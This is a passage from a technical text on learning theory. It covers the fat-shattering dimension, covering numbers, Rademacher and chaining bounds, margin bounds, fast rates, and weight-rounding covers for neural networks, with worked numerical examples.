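The pseudo-dimension counts a function as above a threshold however small the difference, so variations far smaller than ε can make it large or infinite. The fat-shattering dimension excludes such variations by requiring functions to clear the thresholds by a margin γ > 0. It is written fat(γ) and is the largest m for which there are points x_1, …, x_m and thresholds r_1, …, r_m such that, for each labelling, some f in H satisfies f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ at the points labelled 1 and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ at the others.

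Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced this dimension to learning theory. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026), it had appeared earlier in approximation theory, where Tikhomirov attributed it to Kolmogorov. Aiyer and colleagues write γ for the whole gap between high and low outputs, which is 2γ in this report.

fat(γ) never increases as γ grows, and it never exceeds the pseudo-dimension. For 0/1-valued functions, it equals the VC dimension at every γ up to 1/2. As γ tends to zero, fat(γ) approaches the pseudo-dimension, because 2^m functions are enough to produce all labellings of m points, so one can move each threshold into the gap between the outputs above it and those below, leaving a positive margin.

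The class of all non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] has infinite pseudo-dimension. Take any m points x_1 < ... < x_m in [0, 1] and set r_i = i/(m + 1). For any labelling, let f(x_i) be r_i at the points labelled 0 and r_i + 1/(2m + 2) at the points labelled 1. The added 1/(2m + 2) is only half the distance to the next threshold, so the values are still in increasing order.

Such small increases don't help once there is a margin. Suppose non-decreasing functions shatter m points with margin γ. Some f must be high at x_i and low at x_(i+1), so

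r_i + γ ≤ f(x_i) ≤ f(x_(i+1)) ≤ r_(i+1) − γ.

Each threshold is therefore at least 2γ above the one before. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest threshold is at least γ and the highest is at most 1 − γ, which gives 2γm ≤ 1. Conversely, if 2γm ≤ 1, the thresholds γ, 3γ, 5γ, … allow every labelling, because the high value at the i-th point is 2iγ, which equals the low value at the next point. Hence fat(γ) is 1/(2γ) rounded down, which is 10 at γ = 0.05 and 100 at γ = 0.005.

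In 1997, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* that a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 satisfies uniform convergence under every distribution if and only if fat(γ) is finite for every γ above 0. Non-decreasing functions therefore satisfy uniform convergence despite their infinite pseudo-dimension. Alon and colleagues give a different example, the functions on the positive integers with f(x) between 0 and e^(−x). Their pseudo-dimension is also infinite, but only points with e^(−x) ≥ 2γ can be shattered with margin γ, so fat(γ) is ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down, which is 2 at γ = 0.05.

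The fat-shattering dimension can also be far below the number of parameters. Take the linear functions w·x with w and x both of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, and suppose they shatter x_1, …, x_m with margin γ. Give each point a random sign s_i, +1 or −1. The average squared length of Σ s_i x_i is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most m, so some choice of signs gives a length of at most √m. Reversing all the signs if necessary, we can also make Σ s_i r_i non-negative. For the function that is high where s_i = +1 and low where s_i = −1,

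mγ ≤ Σ s_i(w·x_i − r_i) ≤ w·(Σ s_i x_i) ≤ √m.

So m ≤ 1/γ², which is 400 at γ = 0.05. This bound holds even with a million inputs, where the pseudo-dimension is a million. Bartlett later used the size of the weights in a similar way for neural networks.

### Covering numbers from the fat-shattering dimension

A class with a large fat-shattering dimension also has large covering numbers. If H shatters m points with margin γ, the functions for two different labellings differ by at least 2γ at one or more of these points. No centre can be closer than γ to both functions, so an L_∞ cover on these points with ε < γ needs at least 2^m centres.

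In the other direction, Alon and colleagues bound the L_∞ covering number of a class with values between 0 and 1. With d = fat(ε/4), their bound is

N_∞(ε, n) ≤ 2(4n/ε²)^(d log₂(2en/(dε))).

The proof rounds outputs to about b = 2/ε levels and starts with a large family of functions, any two of which differ by at least two levels at some sample point. It then splits the family into pairs of functions. There are only n points and fewer than b²/2 pairs of levels, so many of the function pairs must take the same two levels at the same point. Grouping the functions in these pairs by which of the two levels they take there gives two smaller families.

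The proof then counts the combinations of points and thresholds that each family shatters. If both smaller families shatter the same combination, the original family also shatters it with the new point added, so the original count is at least the sum of the two smaller ones. Each split reduces the number of functions by a factor of about nb² but doubles the guaranteed count. Since H shatters at most d points, there are at most about (2en/(dε))^d combinations, so the number of doublings is at most the exponent in the bound.

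The metric entropy is thus at most of order d(log n)². This bound is general but numerically weak. For non-decreasing functions at ε = 0.05, d is fat(0.0125) = 40, and the bound for n = 1,000 is about 6,520. Rounding each of the 1,000 outputs to one of ten levels covers any class with values between 0 and 1 using 10^1,000 centres, which bounds the metric entropy by about 2,303. With d = 40 and ε = 0.05, the general bound is smaller than the rounding bound only above about 3,600 examples.

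Using monotonicity directly gives far smaller covers. Rounding each value to the nearest of the ten levels 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 produces a non-decreasing list of n levels, and there are C(n + 9, 9) such lists. The metric entropy is therefore at most about 49 for n = 1,000 and 112 for n = 1,000,000, while the general bound gives about 18,120 for the larger sample. Lei Wu's *Statistical Foundation of Learning* (2025) uses a similar rounding argument to get a covering number of roughly n^(1/ε).

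Alon and colleagues asked whether log n could replace (log n)² in general. Rudelson and Vershynin reduced the exponent from 2 to any number above 1, with constants that depend on the choice. Aiyer and colleagues settled most of the question. Let γ₀ be the critical margin, below which fat(γ) is infinite and above which it is finite. As n grows with ε fixed, the L_∞ metric entropy behaves as follows:

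- For ε below γ₀, it grows in proportion to n.
- For ε between γ₀ and 4γ₀, it is at most of order (log n)². Some classes come close to this rate below 2γ₀, but between 2γ₀ and 4γ₀ the best rate is unknown.
- For ε above 4γ₀, it is at most of order log n.

If fat(γ) is finite at every margin, then γ₀ is zero and the log n rate holds for every ε, as Alon and colleagues had conjectured. The older bound remains in use because it is explicit. For instance, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses it to bound the L_∞ metric entropy of a class of deep networks in terms of the class's fat-shattering dimension.

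For the L_2 distance, the sample size disappears altogether. Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, proved that every class of functions with values between −1 and 1 satisfies

N_2(ε, n) ≤ (2/ε)^(K·fat(cε)) for 0 < ε < 1,

where K and c are positive constants that do not depend on the class. The same holds for every finite q, with constants that depend on q. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) states a version for outputs in any interval from a to b.

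Mendelson and Vershynin also split a packing repeatedly into high and low groups, but with the L_2 distance each split loses fewer functions. Functions that are far apart on average must have widely spread values at some sample point, so splitting there keeps most of them. Starting from N functions, the splitting produces at least √N groups. To remove the dependence on n, they show that the N functions stay at least half as far apart on a random subset of the sample, of size proportional to (log N)/ε⁴. They then use this subset in place of the full sample in the count.

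Mendelson and Vershynin give no values for K and c, so their theorem shows how L_2 covering numbers grow but does not give a numerical bound for a given class. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues have since obtained L_2 covers at the optimal scale, which removes the loss in the margin caused by the constant c.

For non-decreasing functions with values in [0, 1], the metric entropy in the L_1 distance has a bound that does not depend on the sample size n. If n is a multiple of 20, we can divide the sample in increasing order into 20 blocks of equal size and replace f on each block by the midpoint between its first and last values there. The error on a block is at most half the rise of f across it. The rises add up to at most 1 and each block holds 1/20 of the sample, so the average error is at most 1/40. Rounding the 20 midpoints to the nearest of 20 evenly spaced levels adds at most another 1/40.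 There are C(39, 19), or about 6.9 × 10^10, non-decreasing lists of 20 such levels, so the L_1 metric entropy at ε = 0.05 is at most 25.

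## From a covering number to a generalisation bound

The finite-class bound applies to any finite set of functions, including the centres of a cover. Every other function in the class lies near a centre, so its errors are close to that centre's. A bound for the centres therefore extends to the whole class, with a small extra term for the approximation.

### One cover at one scale

Let the loss take values between 0 and 1. Suppose that N centres cover H in a strong sense: every f in H has a centre g whose loss differs from that of f by at most ε on every possible example, whether or not it is in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N centres satisfy the finite-class bound. Moving from f to its centre changes the expected error by at most ε and the training error by at most ε, so every f in H satisfies

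|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2ε + √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Kakade and Wu both prove this bound, with slightly different constants. The cover does not depend on the data, so one can pick the ε that minimises the right-hand side.

Suppose the functions are linear, w·x with ten inputs, where w and x have length at most 1, the labels y lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is |w·x − y|/2. Moving w by at most 2ε changes the loss by at most ε, so it is enough to cover the ball of possible weights at radius 2ε. A largest possible set of points in the ball that are all more than 2ε apart is such a cover, because any point it left uncovered could be added to the set. The balls of radius ε around these points do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/ε)^10 points.

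With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.113 at ε = 0.05 and 0.021 at ε = 0.0005. An unnecessarily fine cover raises the bound only slightly here, because the metric entropy depends on ε only through a logarithm. Even at ε = 10^(−9), the bound is 0.032.

Many classes have no finite cover of this kind. For example, no finite set of functions approximates every linear function at every input if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Under the 0–1 loss, even the class of rays has no such cover for ε below 1/2.

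### A cover on the sample

The standard theorem needs a cover only on a finite sample. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, prove it for functions and labels with values between 0 and 1 and the squared loss (f(x) − y)²:

P(some f in H has |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε) ≤ 4 N_1(ε/16, 2n) exp(−nε²/32).

The first step of the two-sample proof still applies, so we only need to bound the probability that some f has errors on the two samples that differ by at least ε/2. These errors depend on f only through its values at the 2n sampled inputs.

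Now fix the 2n examples and take an L_1 cover of the losses on them with radius ε/8. The error on each sample is an average over n examples, while the L_1 distance averages over all 2n. Replacing f by its centre therefore changes the difference between the two errors by at most twice ε/8, and the centre's errors still differ by at least ε/4. A cover of the functions supplies the cover of the losses, because

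|(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²| = |f(x) − g(x)| · |f(x) + g(x) − 2y| ≤ 2|f(x) − g(x)|.

A cover of the functions at radius ε/16 is therefore enough. Finally, we use a fair coin flip for each pair to assign its two examples to the two samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the samples differ by at least ε/4 for one centre is at most 2 exp(−nε²/32). A union bound over the centres completes the proof.

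The cover has to include both samples. The coins move examples between the two samples but leave the combined set of 2n examples unchanged, so the same cover works for every outcome. A cover of the training sample alone would change with the coins, and its centres could be far from f on the second sample.

Linear functions of ten inputs, with weights of any size and outputs clipped to the range from 0 to 1, have pseudo-dimension 11, so Haussler's result bounds their covering number. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the gap to about 0.157. The theorem's exponent is nε²/32, compared with 2nε² in the finite-class bound, so it requires 64 times as many examples for the same number of functions.

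Anthony and Bartlett note that the proof hardly depends on the squared loss. The same theorem holds with radius ε/(8ρ) for any loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most ρ times the change in f(x).

### Rademacher complexity

Covers also lead to a sharper bound by way of a quantity that averages over the coins instead of applying a union bound to them. Let s_1, …, s_n be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of H on the sample is

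Rad(H) = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) ],

where the expectation is over the signs (for an infinite class, the maximum is a supremum). It is the average success of the class at matching random noise. A single function has complexity 0, because its correlation with the signs is as often negative as positive. The two constant functions −1 and 1 have complexity of about √(2/(πn)), or 0.008 for n = 10,000. A class with values −1 and 1 that shatters the sample has complexity 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use a definition that is larger by a factor of 2 and takes absolute values.

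Let G be the class of losses, the functions that send (x, y) to ℓ(f(x), y) for f in H. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in H satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad(G) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

To prove this, let Z be the largest value of R(f) − R̂(f) over the class. Changing one training example changes Z by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity whose changes are bounded in this way. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Z exceeds its expectation by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

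Rosasco shows in *Learning bounds for ERM* that the expectation of Z is at most twice the average Rademacher complexity. The proof again replaces the expected error with the error on a second sample. This cannot decrease the expectation, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the average. Swapping the two examples in a pair reverses the sign of their contribution, so we can multiply each of the n contributions by a random sign without changing the expectation. Splitting the result into one sum for each sample gives two Rademacher complexities. Applying McDiarmid's inequality a second time replaces the average complexity with the complexity on the actual sample and contributes the other two thirds of the last term.

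The bound adapts to the distribution because it uses only the inputs that occur. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that a single sample and a single draw of signs are enough to estimate the complexity. But computing the estimate requires finding the function that best matches the signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes. If a class of classifiers shatters the sample, its losses have complexity 1/2 and the bound is vacuous.

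By the contraction lemma of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, Rad(G) is at most ρ Rad(H) when the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in f(x). The class of all weighted averages of functions in H has the same complexity as H, because a weighted average never matches the signs better than the best function in it.

### Dudley's chaining inequality

For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity. If the class has N functions and each has an L_2 norm of at most B on the sample, meaning an L_2 distance of at most B from the zero function, then

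Rad ≤ B√( 2 ln N / n ).

The proof exponentiates the sums. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(λ Σ s_i f(x_i)) over the signs is at most exp(λ²nB²/2). The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the N exponentials, so the average maximum is at most (ln N)/λ + λnB²/2. Choosing λ to minimise this bound and dividing by n gives the lemma.

Applied to the centres of one cover, the lemma gives a one-scale bound for functions with values between −1 and 1:

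Rad(H) ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N_2(ε) / n ),

where N_2(ε) is the L_2 covering number on the sample. This is wasteful. The lemma treats the N_2(ε) centres as unrelated functions of full size, although most of them lie very close to one another. Chaining, a method due to Richard Dudley, uses this closeness.

Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, gives the derivation. Let B be the largest L_2 norm in H, and let ε_j = B/2^j. For each j take a smallest ε_j-cover, starting with the zero function alone for j = 0, and let f_j be the centre nearest to f in the j-th cover. Then f is the end of a chain of corrections:

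f = (f_1 − f_0) + (f_2 − f_1) + … + (f_m − f_(m−1)) + (f − f_m).

The remainder f − f_m has norm at most ε_m, so it contributes at most ε_m to the complexity. By the triangle inequality, the link f_j − f_(j−1) has norm at most ε_j + ε_(j−1) = 3ε_j. There are at most N_2(ε_j) · N_2(ε_(j−1)) such links, which is no more than N_2(ε_j)². By Massart's lemma, the j-th links together contribute at most

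3ε_j √( 4 ln N_2(ε_j) / n ) = 6ε_j √( ln N_2(ε_j) / n ).

Since ε_j is twice ε_j − ε_(j+1), this equals 12/√n times the area of a rectangle of width ε_j − ε_(j+1) and height √(ln N_2(ε_j)). Covering numbers only grow as ε shrinks, so the rectangle lies under the curve √(ln N_2(ε)) between ε_(j+1) and ε_j. Adding the rectangles bounds the sum by an integral from ε_(m+1) upwards. For a given α, stop at the last m for which ε_m is at least 2α. Then ε_(m+1) is at least α and ε_m is at most 4α, which gives Dudley's inequality:

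Rad(H) ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of { 4α + (12/√n) ∫_α^∞ √(ln N_2(ε)) dε }.

The integrand is zero for ε above B because the zero function alone covers the whole class. Wu attributes the gain to the size of the functions in Massart's lemma, because the covers with the most centres now supply only the shortest links.

### How the rates compare

The table shows the order of the bound on Rad(H) for functions with values between −1 and 1, for the best choice of ε or α.

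| Metric entropy ln N_2(ε) | One scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| d ln(1/ε) | √(d ln(n)/n) | √(d/n) |
| ε^(−p), p below 2 | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(−1/2) |
| A²/ε² | √A · n^(−1/4) | A ln(n)/√n |
| ε^(−p), p above 2 | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(−1/p) |

In the first row, the integral of √(ln(1/ε)) from 0 to 1 converges to √π/2, so the bound is about 10.6√(d/n). Haussler's bound gives essentially this entropy for classes of VC dimension d, which lets chaining remove the extra logarithm from the two-sample bound.

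Chaining improves only the rate. For d = 11 and n = 100,000, the one-scale bound is 0.039 and the chaining bound is 0.112. The logarithm in the one-scale bound grows so slowly that it outweighs the chaining bound's factor of 10.6 only after about 10^46 examples per unit of d.

Chaining helps more when the entropy grows like a power of 1/ε. For example, the class of non-decreasing functions has entropy of at most about ln(n)/ε. Covering it at a single scale gives a bound of about (ln(n)/n)^(1/3), while chaining gives about √(ln(n)/n). Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as much data with a single scale and about four times as much with chaining. Wu attributes the slower rate to the proof method, not to the complexity of monotone functions.

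Entropy of A²/ε² is the borderline case for chaining, because the integral of A/ε diverges at zero, but only logarithmically. Stopping the integral at α = 3A/√n gives a bound of (12A/√n)(1 + ln(√n/(3A))). A bound that uses a single scale is the sum of ε and √2·A/(ε√n), and choosing ε to balance these two terms makes it of order n^(−1/4). With A = 1, the chaining bound becomes smaller than the single-scale bound at about 1.6 million examples. At 100 million examples, the chaining bound is 0.011 and the single-scale bound is 0.024.

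The linear functions w·x with w and x of length at most 1 have entropy of order 1/ε², up to a logarithm, in any number of dimensions. The random-sign argument that bounded the fat-shattering dimension also gives Rad(H) ≤ 1/√n directly for this class. Chaining is therefore not always the best method, but it applies to classes for which nobody knows a direct calculation.

For p above 2 the integral diverges faster, and Dudley's inequality in its original form, with α = 0, gives no bound. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* shows that stopping at α of order n^(−1/p) gives the rate n^(−1/p). For p = 4, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with chaining and 64 times as much with a cover at a single scale.

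Bartlett and Mendelson obtain the same three regimes, up to logarithmic factors, when the fat-shattering dimension grows like ε^(−p). *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* addresses a gap of order ln²(1/ε) in earlier estimates of the sample size needed for such classes.

### From network outputs to classification errors

The 0–1 loss breaks the link between a cover of a network's outputs and a cover of its losses. Two networks whose scores differ by a millionth can give an input different labels, so their losses there can differ by 1. The remedy is a loss with a gradual slope. For an example with margin t, the ramp loss is

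- 1 if t is at most 0,
- 1 − t/γ if t lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if t is at least γ.

The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and it is 0 on every example that the network classifies correctly with a margin of at least γ. If no score changes by more than ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε. The slope of the ramp loss is at most 1/γ in magnitude, so the loss changes by at most 2ε/γ. A cover of the scores with radius εγ/2 therefore gives a cover of the losses with radius ε.

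Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from the bound that results. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H has an expected classification error of at most

(share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2 Rad(G_γ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where G_γ is the class of ramp losses. If the scores have entropy A²/ε², the ramp losses have entropy 4A²/(γε)², and chaining makes the middle term of order (A/γ) ln(n)/√n. A larger γ shrinks this term but counts more training examples as errors. Although the bound is for a γ fixed in advance, one can apply it to γ = 1, 1/2, 1/4, … with δ divided among them, and then choose γ after training at very little cost.

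Consider a linear classifier that labels x by the sign of w·x, where w and x have length at most 1. Its margin is w·x if the correct label is positive and −w·x if it is negative. By the contraction lemma, Rad(G_γ) is at most 1/(γ√n). For γ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms of the bound add up to 0.076. If 5% of the training examples have a margin below 0.1, the expected error is at most 12.6%, even if x has a million coordinates. The VC bound is vacuous in that many dimensions because half-spaces can shatter the whole sample.

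For more than two classes, the contraction lemma does not apply directly, because the margin depends on several scores at once. Earlier work bounded the complexity of each score separately, which introduced a factor of √k for k classes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoid an explicit dependence on k by covering all the scores together, and they write that covering numbers seem essential for this.

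An older argument uses an L_∞ cover with radius γ/2 instead of the ramp. If f has a margin of at least γ on a training example, its centre has a margin of at least γ/2 there. If f mislabels an example in the second sample, its centre has a margin of at most γ/2 on that example. So if f has a large gap between the two samples, its centre does too.

These bounds are useful only if training produces large margins. Anthony and Bartlett give one reason to expect large margins from networks trained on squared error. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the network predicts 1 when its output exceeds 1/2, and the margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of 1/2. An example with margin below γ then has a squared error above (1/2 − γ)². If the average squared error on the training sample is 0.01, at most 6.25% of the examples can have a margin below 0.1.

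### Fast rates for squared loss

Rademacher complexity cannot give a rate faster than 1/√n for any class that contains two clearly different functions, since even the class containing only the constants −1 and 1 has complexity of that order. The generalisation gap is usually no smaller, because with noisy labels the training error of even one fixed function fluctuates by about 1/√n.

The excess error R(f̂) − R(f*) can be much smaller, where f̂ minimises the training error and f* the expected error. The noise in the labels affects the errors of both functions, and much of it cancels in the difference. For squared loss this cancellation is strong. Suppose that functions and labels lie between 0 and 1, and that f*(x) is the average label at each input x. For any f in H, let D_f = (f(x) − y)² − (f*(x) − y)² be its excess loss on one example. Its expectation is

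r = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²],

and since |D_f| is at most 2|f(x) − f*(x)|, its variance is at most 4r. A function that is only slightly worse than f* therefore has an excess loss that varies little.

Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, turns this into a probability. The chance that f does at least as well as f* on the training sample is at most exp(−3nr/28), where Hoeffding's inequality would give an exponent proportional to nr². For a class of N functions, the union bound shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

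R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ (28/3) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With ln N = 100, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.001. Twice the finite-class bound limits the same excess error without using the variance, and its value is 0.014.

For infinite classes, Anthony and Bartlett replace N by an L_1 covering number at a scale proportional to the target error. A class of pseudo-dimension d then has an excess error of order d ln(n)/n. Wee Sun Lee, Bartlett and Robert Williamson showed that f* need not equal the average label if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. In a convex class, f* is the closest point to the average label, and a geometric argument shows that r is still no larger than the expected excess loss, so the variance bound holds.

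The fast rate can fail when the class is not convex. Suppose a learner must predict a single number, and the class allows only values from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. If the average label is 0.5 + η for some small η > 0, the best prediction is 0.6, and predicting 0.4 instead increases the expected error by 0.4η. To choose correctly between them, the learner must determine whether the average is above or below 0.5, which takes on the order of 1/η² examples. The excess error therefore falls only like 1/√n.

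Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, obtain fast rates under a different condition, which needs neither squared loss nor convexity. A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so a function with a small expected error also has a training error that varies little. With N an L_∞ covering number of the losses on 2n examples, at a scale proportional to ε, the number of examples needed for an excess error of ε is of order

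(R(f*)/ε² + 1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

If R(f*) is at most of order ε, the second term dominates and the rate is again ln N/n.

Whether a class of neural networks is convex depends on how the class is defined. Anthony and Bartlett prove that two-layer sigmoid networks with a fixed number k of hidden units do not form a convex class, since the average of two such networks generally needs 2k units. If the parameters are also restricted to a closed, bounded set, the slow rate is unavoidable for some distributions. Two-layer networks with any number of hidden units and a limit on the total size of the output weights do form a convex class, so they can attain the fast rate when their covering numbers are small enough.

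## Covering a network by rounding its weights

Applying these bounds to a neural network requires a covering number for the functions it can compute. The simplest way to build a cover is to limit every weight and bias to the range from −B to B and round each one to the nearest point of a grid. There are only finitely many rounded networks, and if the grid is fine enough, every network in the class computes nearly the same function as its rounded version.

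### How a rounding error grows from layer to layer

Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, let every weight and bias be at most B in size, with B at least 1, and let h be the largest number of values that any unit receives. Suppose the activation function is 0 at 0 and has a slope of at most 1, as ReLU does. A first-layer unit adds up at most h weighted inputs and a bias, so its output is at most (h + 1)B in size. By the same argument, outputs in layer i are at most ((h + 1)B)^i in size.

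Now take a second network whose parameters all lie within η of those of the first, and let Δ_i be the largest difference between the outputs of corresponding units in layer i. If a unit receives z in the first network and z′ in the second, its incoming sums differ by

w·z + b − (w′·z′ + b′) = w·(z − z′) + (w − w′)·z′ + (b − b′).

The first term on the right is the error inherited from earlier layers, which is at most hBΔ_(i−1). The other two are the new error from this layer's own parameters. Together they are at most η(h + 1)^i B^(i−1), because z′ can be as large as ((h + 1)B)^(i−1). Adding the inherited and new errors over all L layers gives

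Δ_L ≤ ηL(h + 1)^L B^(L−1).

To make this at most ε, set η = ε/(L(h + 1)^L B^(L−1)). Cutting the range from −B to B into intervals of length at most 2η and rounding to their midpoints moves no parameter by more than η and uses at most 2B/η midpoints. The number of rounded networks is therefore at most (2B/η)^W, and

ln N_∞(ε) ≤ W( L ln((h + 1)B) + ln(2L/ε) ),

which is of order W(L ln(hB) + ln(1/ε)). Each layer can multiply an error by hB, so every weight needs about L log₂(hB) binary digits to offset this growth, and another log₂(1/ε) for the accuracy of the output.

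The cover works at every input between 0 and 1, including those outside the sample. It is therefore the strong kind of cover that the one-scale bound requires, and the metric entropy does not depend on n.

### Two networks with numbers

The 1,000-weight network has L = 2 and h = 37. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the grid needs 2 × 38²/0.001 = 2,888,000 values per weight, or about 21.5 bits. The metric entropy is at most 1,000 × ln(2,888,000), about 14,876.

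Suppose the labels and the clipped outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the one-scale bound is 0.088. This is slightly smaller than the 0.105 obtained by counting the settings of 32-bit weights, even though the cover allows the weights to be any real numbers from −1 to 1. Allowing weights up to 10 adds WL ln 10, about 4,605, to the entropy and raises the bound to 0.101.

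The three layers of the 784-100-100-1 network receive 784, 100 and 100 values, so 785 × 101 × 101 can replace (h + 1)^L. With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the entropy is at most about 1.8 million. The pseudo-dimension bound was about 18 million at the same ε, and it controlled only the L_1 distance.

### Comparison with the VC rate

The leading term, WL ln(hB), closely resembles the rate WL log W for the VC dimension of ReLU networks. The factor L arises here because rounding errors grow from layer to layer, whereas in the VC dimension rate it arises because early weights move the boundaries at which later units switch.

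The main drawback of rounding is that it requires a limit B on the size of the weights. The entropy bound tends to infinity with B, whereas the VC dimension does not depend on the size of the weights. This drawback is small in practice because B appears only inside a logarithm. For the 784-100-100-1 network at ε = 0.05, the rounding bound stays below the bound from the pseudo-dimension until B reaches about 10^26.

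Rounding works for any activation function with a bounded slope. With sigmoid units in the 784-100-100-1 network, it gives a metric entropy of only about 1.4 million at B = 1 and ε = 0.05, while the upper bound on the VC dimension was about 3.2 × 10^14. The entropy bound is lower than for ReLU because a sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4 and its outputs never exceed 1. Rounding gives no cover for threshold units, because a tiny change in a weight can switch their output from 0 to 1. Their VC dimension, however, is easy to bound.

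The two methods also depend on ε differently. A class with VC or pseudo-dimension of order WL log W has an entropy of about that dimension times ln(1/ε). Rounding instead adds W ln(1/ε) to the leading term, so in a deep network, refining the cover increases the entropy much less than it does with the dimension-based method.

### Matching lower bounds

A cover built by hand could be far larger than necessary, since many different weight settings compute the same function. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved that for ReLU networks it is not, up to a constant factor. For all networks of width at most h and depth at most L, with weights of size at most B, they show that the metric entropy lies between two constant multiples of

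h²L · log( (h + 1)^L B^L / ε ).

Such networks have up to about h²L weights, so this is the rate that rounding gives. The upper bound holds for every width and depth, and the lower bound holds when both are at least 60.

The lower bound comes from piecewise linear functions of a single input. Half of the layers can compute any such function with on the order of h²L evenly spaced breakpoints, provided its height stays below some small limit. The other half multiply the height by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. If the function can take any height up to E at each breakpoint, roughly E/ε of those heights are distinguishable. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions is therefore about h²L log(E/ε), and log E is of order L log(hB). These functions differ on average over the interval, so using the L_1 distance instead of the largest difference would not lower the rate.

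Ou and Bölcskei obtain a constant of 30 for the upper bound and 1/92,160,000 for the lower, a ratio of nearly three billion, and they note that both could be improved. The result establishes how entropy scales with width, depth, B and ε, but only loosely constrains its value for a given network.

It also implies that an evenly spaced grid uses as few bits as possible, up to a constant. Whatever finite set of values the weights may take, approximating every network in the class to within ε requires a number of bits per weight proportional to L log(hB) + log(1/ε). For networks stored at a fixed number of bits, the entropy follows the same formula while ε is large. Once ε is too small for the stored precision, the entropy stops growing and is proportional to the total number of bits, as in the finite-class bound.

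If the weights are unbounded, no finite cover of the raw outputs exists. Ou and Bölcskei clip the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 and combine the VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues with the theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin. The resulting L_2 entropy is of order h²L² log(hL) log(1/ε). This product of logarithms is typical of bounds derived from VC dimension.

### Regression with networks that grow with the sample

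These covers are mainly used in regression, where a learner estimates an unknown function g from noisy values y_i = g(x_i) + noise. A small network cannot represent g accurately, and a large one has high entropy, which raises the bound on its estimation error. Statisticians therefore let the network grow with the sample size n and look for the size that balances the two errors.

Let f̂ minimise the average squared error on the training sample over a class H, and suppose that some function in H lies within ε of g. Ou and Bölcskei state the general bound, which they assemble from earlier work, as

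E[(f̂(x) − g(x))²] ≤ C( ε² + (ln N_∞(ε²) + 1)/n ),

where C depends on the noise level and on a limit on the outputs. The first term is the approximation error. The second is the entropy divided by n and not by √n, thanks to the fast rate for squared loss. Covering at the finer scale ε² at most doubles the ln(1/ε) term.

Suppose g is a β-smooth function of d inputs, meaning roughly that its derivatives up to order β exist and are bounded. (Here d is the number of inputs, not the VC dimension.) Divide the cube of possible inputs into cells of side r. A Taylor polynomial approximates g on one cell with an error of order r^β, so an error of ε requires r of order ε^(1/β), and the cube has about r^(−d) = ε^(−d/β) such cells. Each cell needs a fixed number of coefficients, and suitable networks can encode them all with W of order ε^(−d/β), up to logarithms. If depth grows at most logarithmically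 and the weights at most polynomially in 1/ε, the entropy is of the same order as W, again up to logarithms. The total error is then of order

ε² + ε^(−d/β)/n.

The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)), which gives the rate

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

No estimator has a better worst-case rate over β-smooth functions. The rate gets much worse as the number of inputs d grows. With β = 2 and d = 4 it is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as much data. With the same β and 784 inputs, as in the larger network above, halving the error takes 2^197 times as much. The optimal W is of order n^(d/(2β+d)), which grows more slowly than n, so for large samples the best network in this theory has fewer weights than examples.

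Johannes Schmidt-Hieber established this rate for deep ReLU networks in 2020, up to logarithmic factors. His theorem covers functions built by composing simpler ones. If each component depends on only a few variables, that number essentially replaces d in the rate, which is one explanation of how networks could learn functions of many inputs. The networks have depth of order log n, and most of their weights must be zero. The learner would have to search over all possible positions of the non-zero weights, which is impractical.

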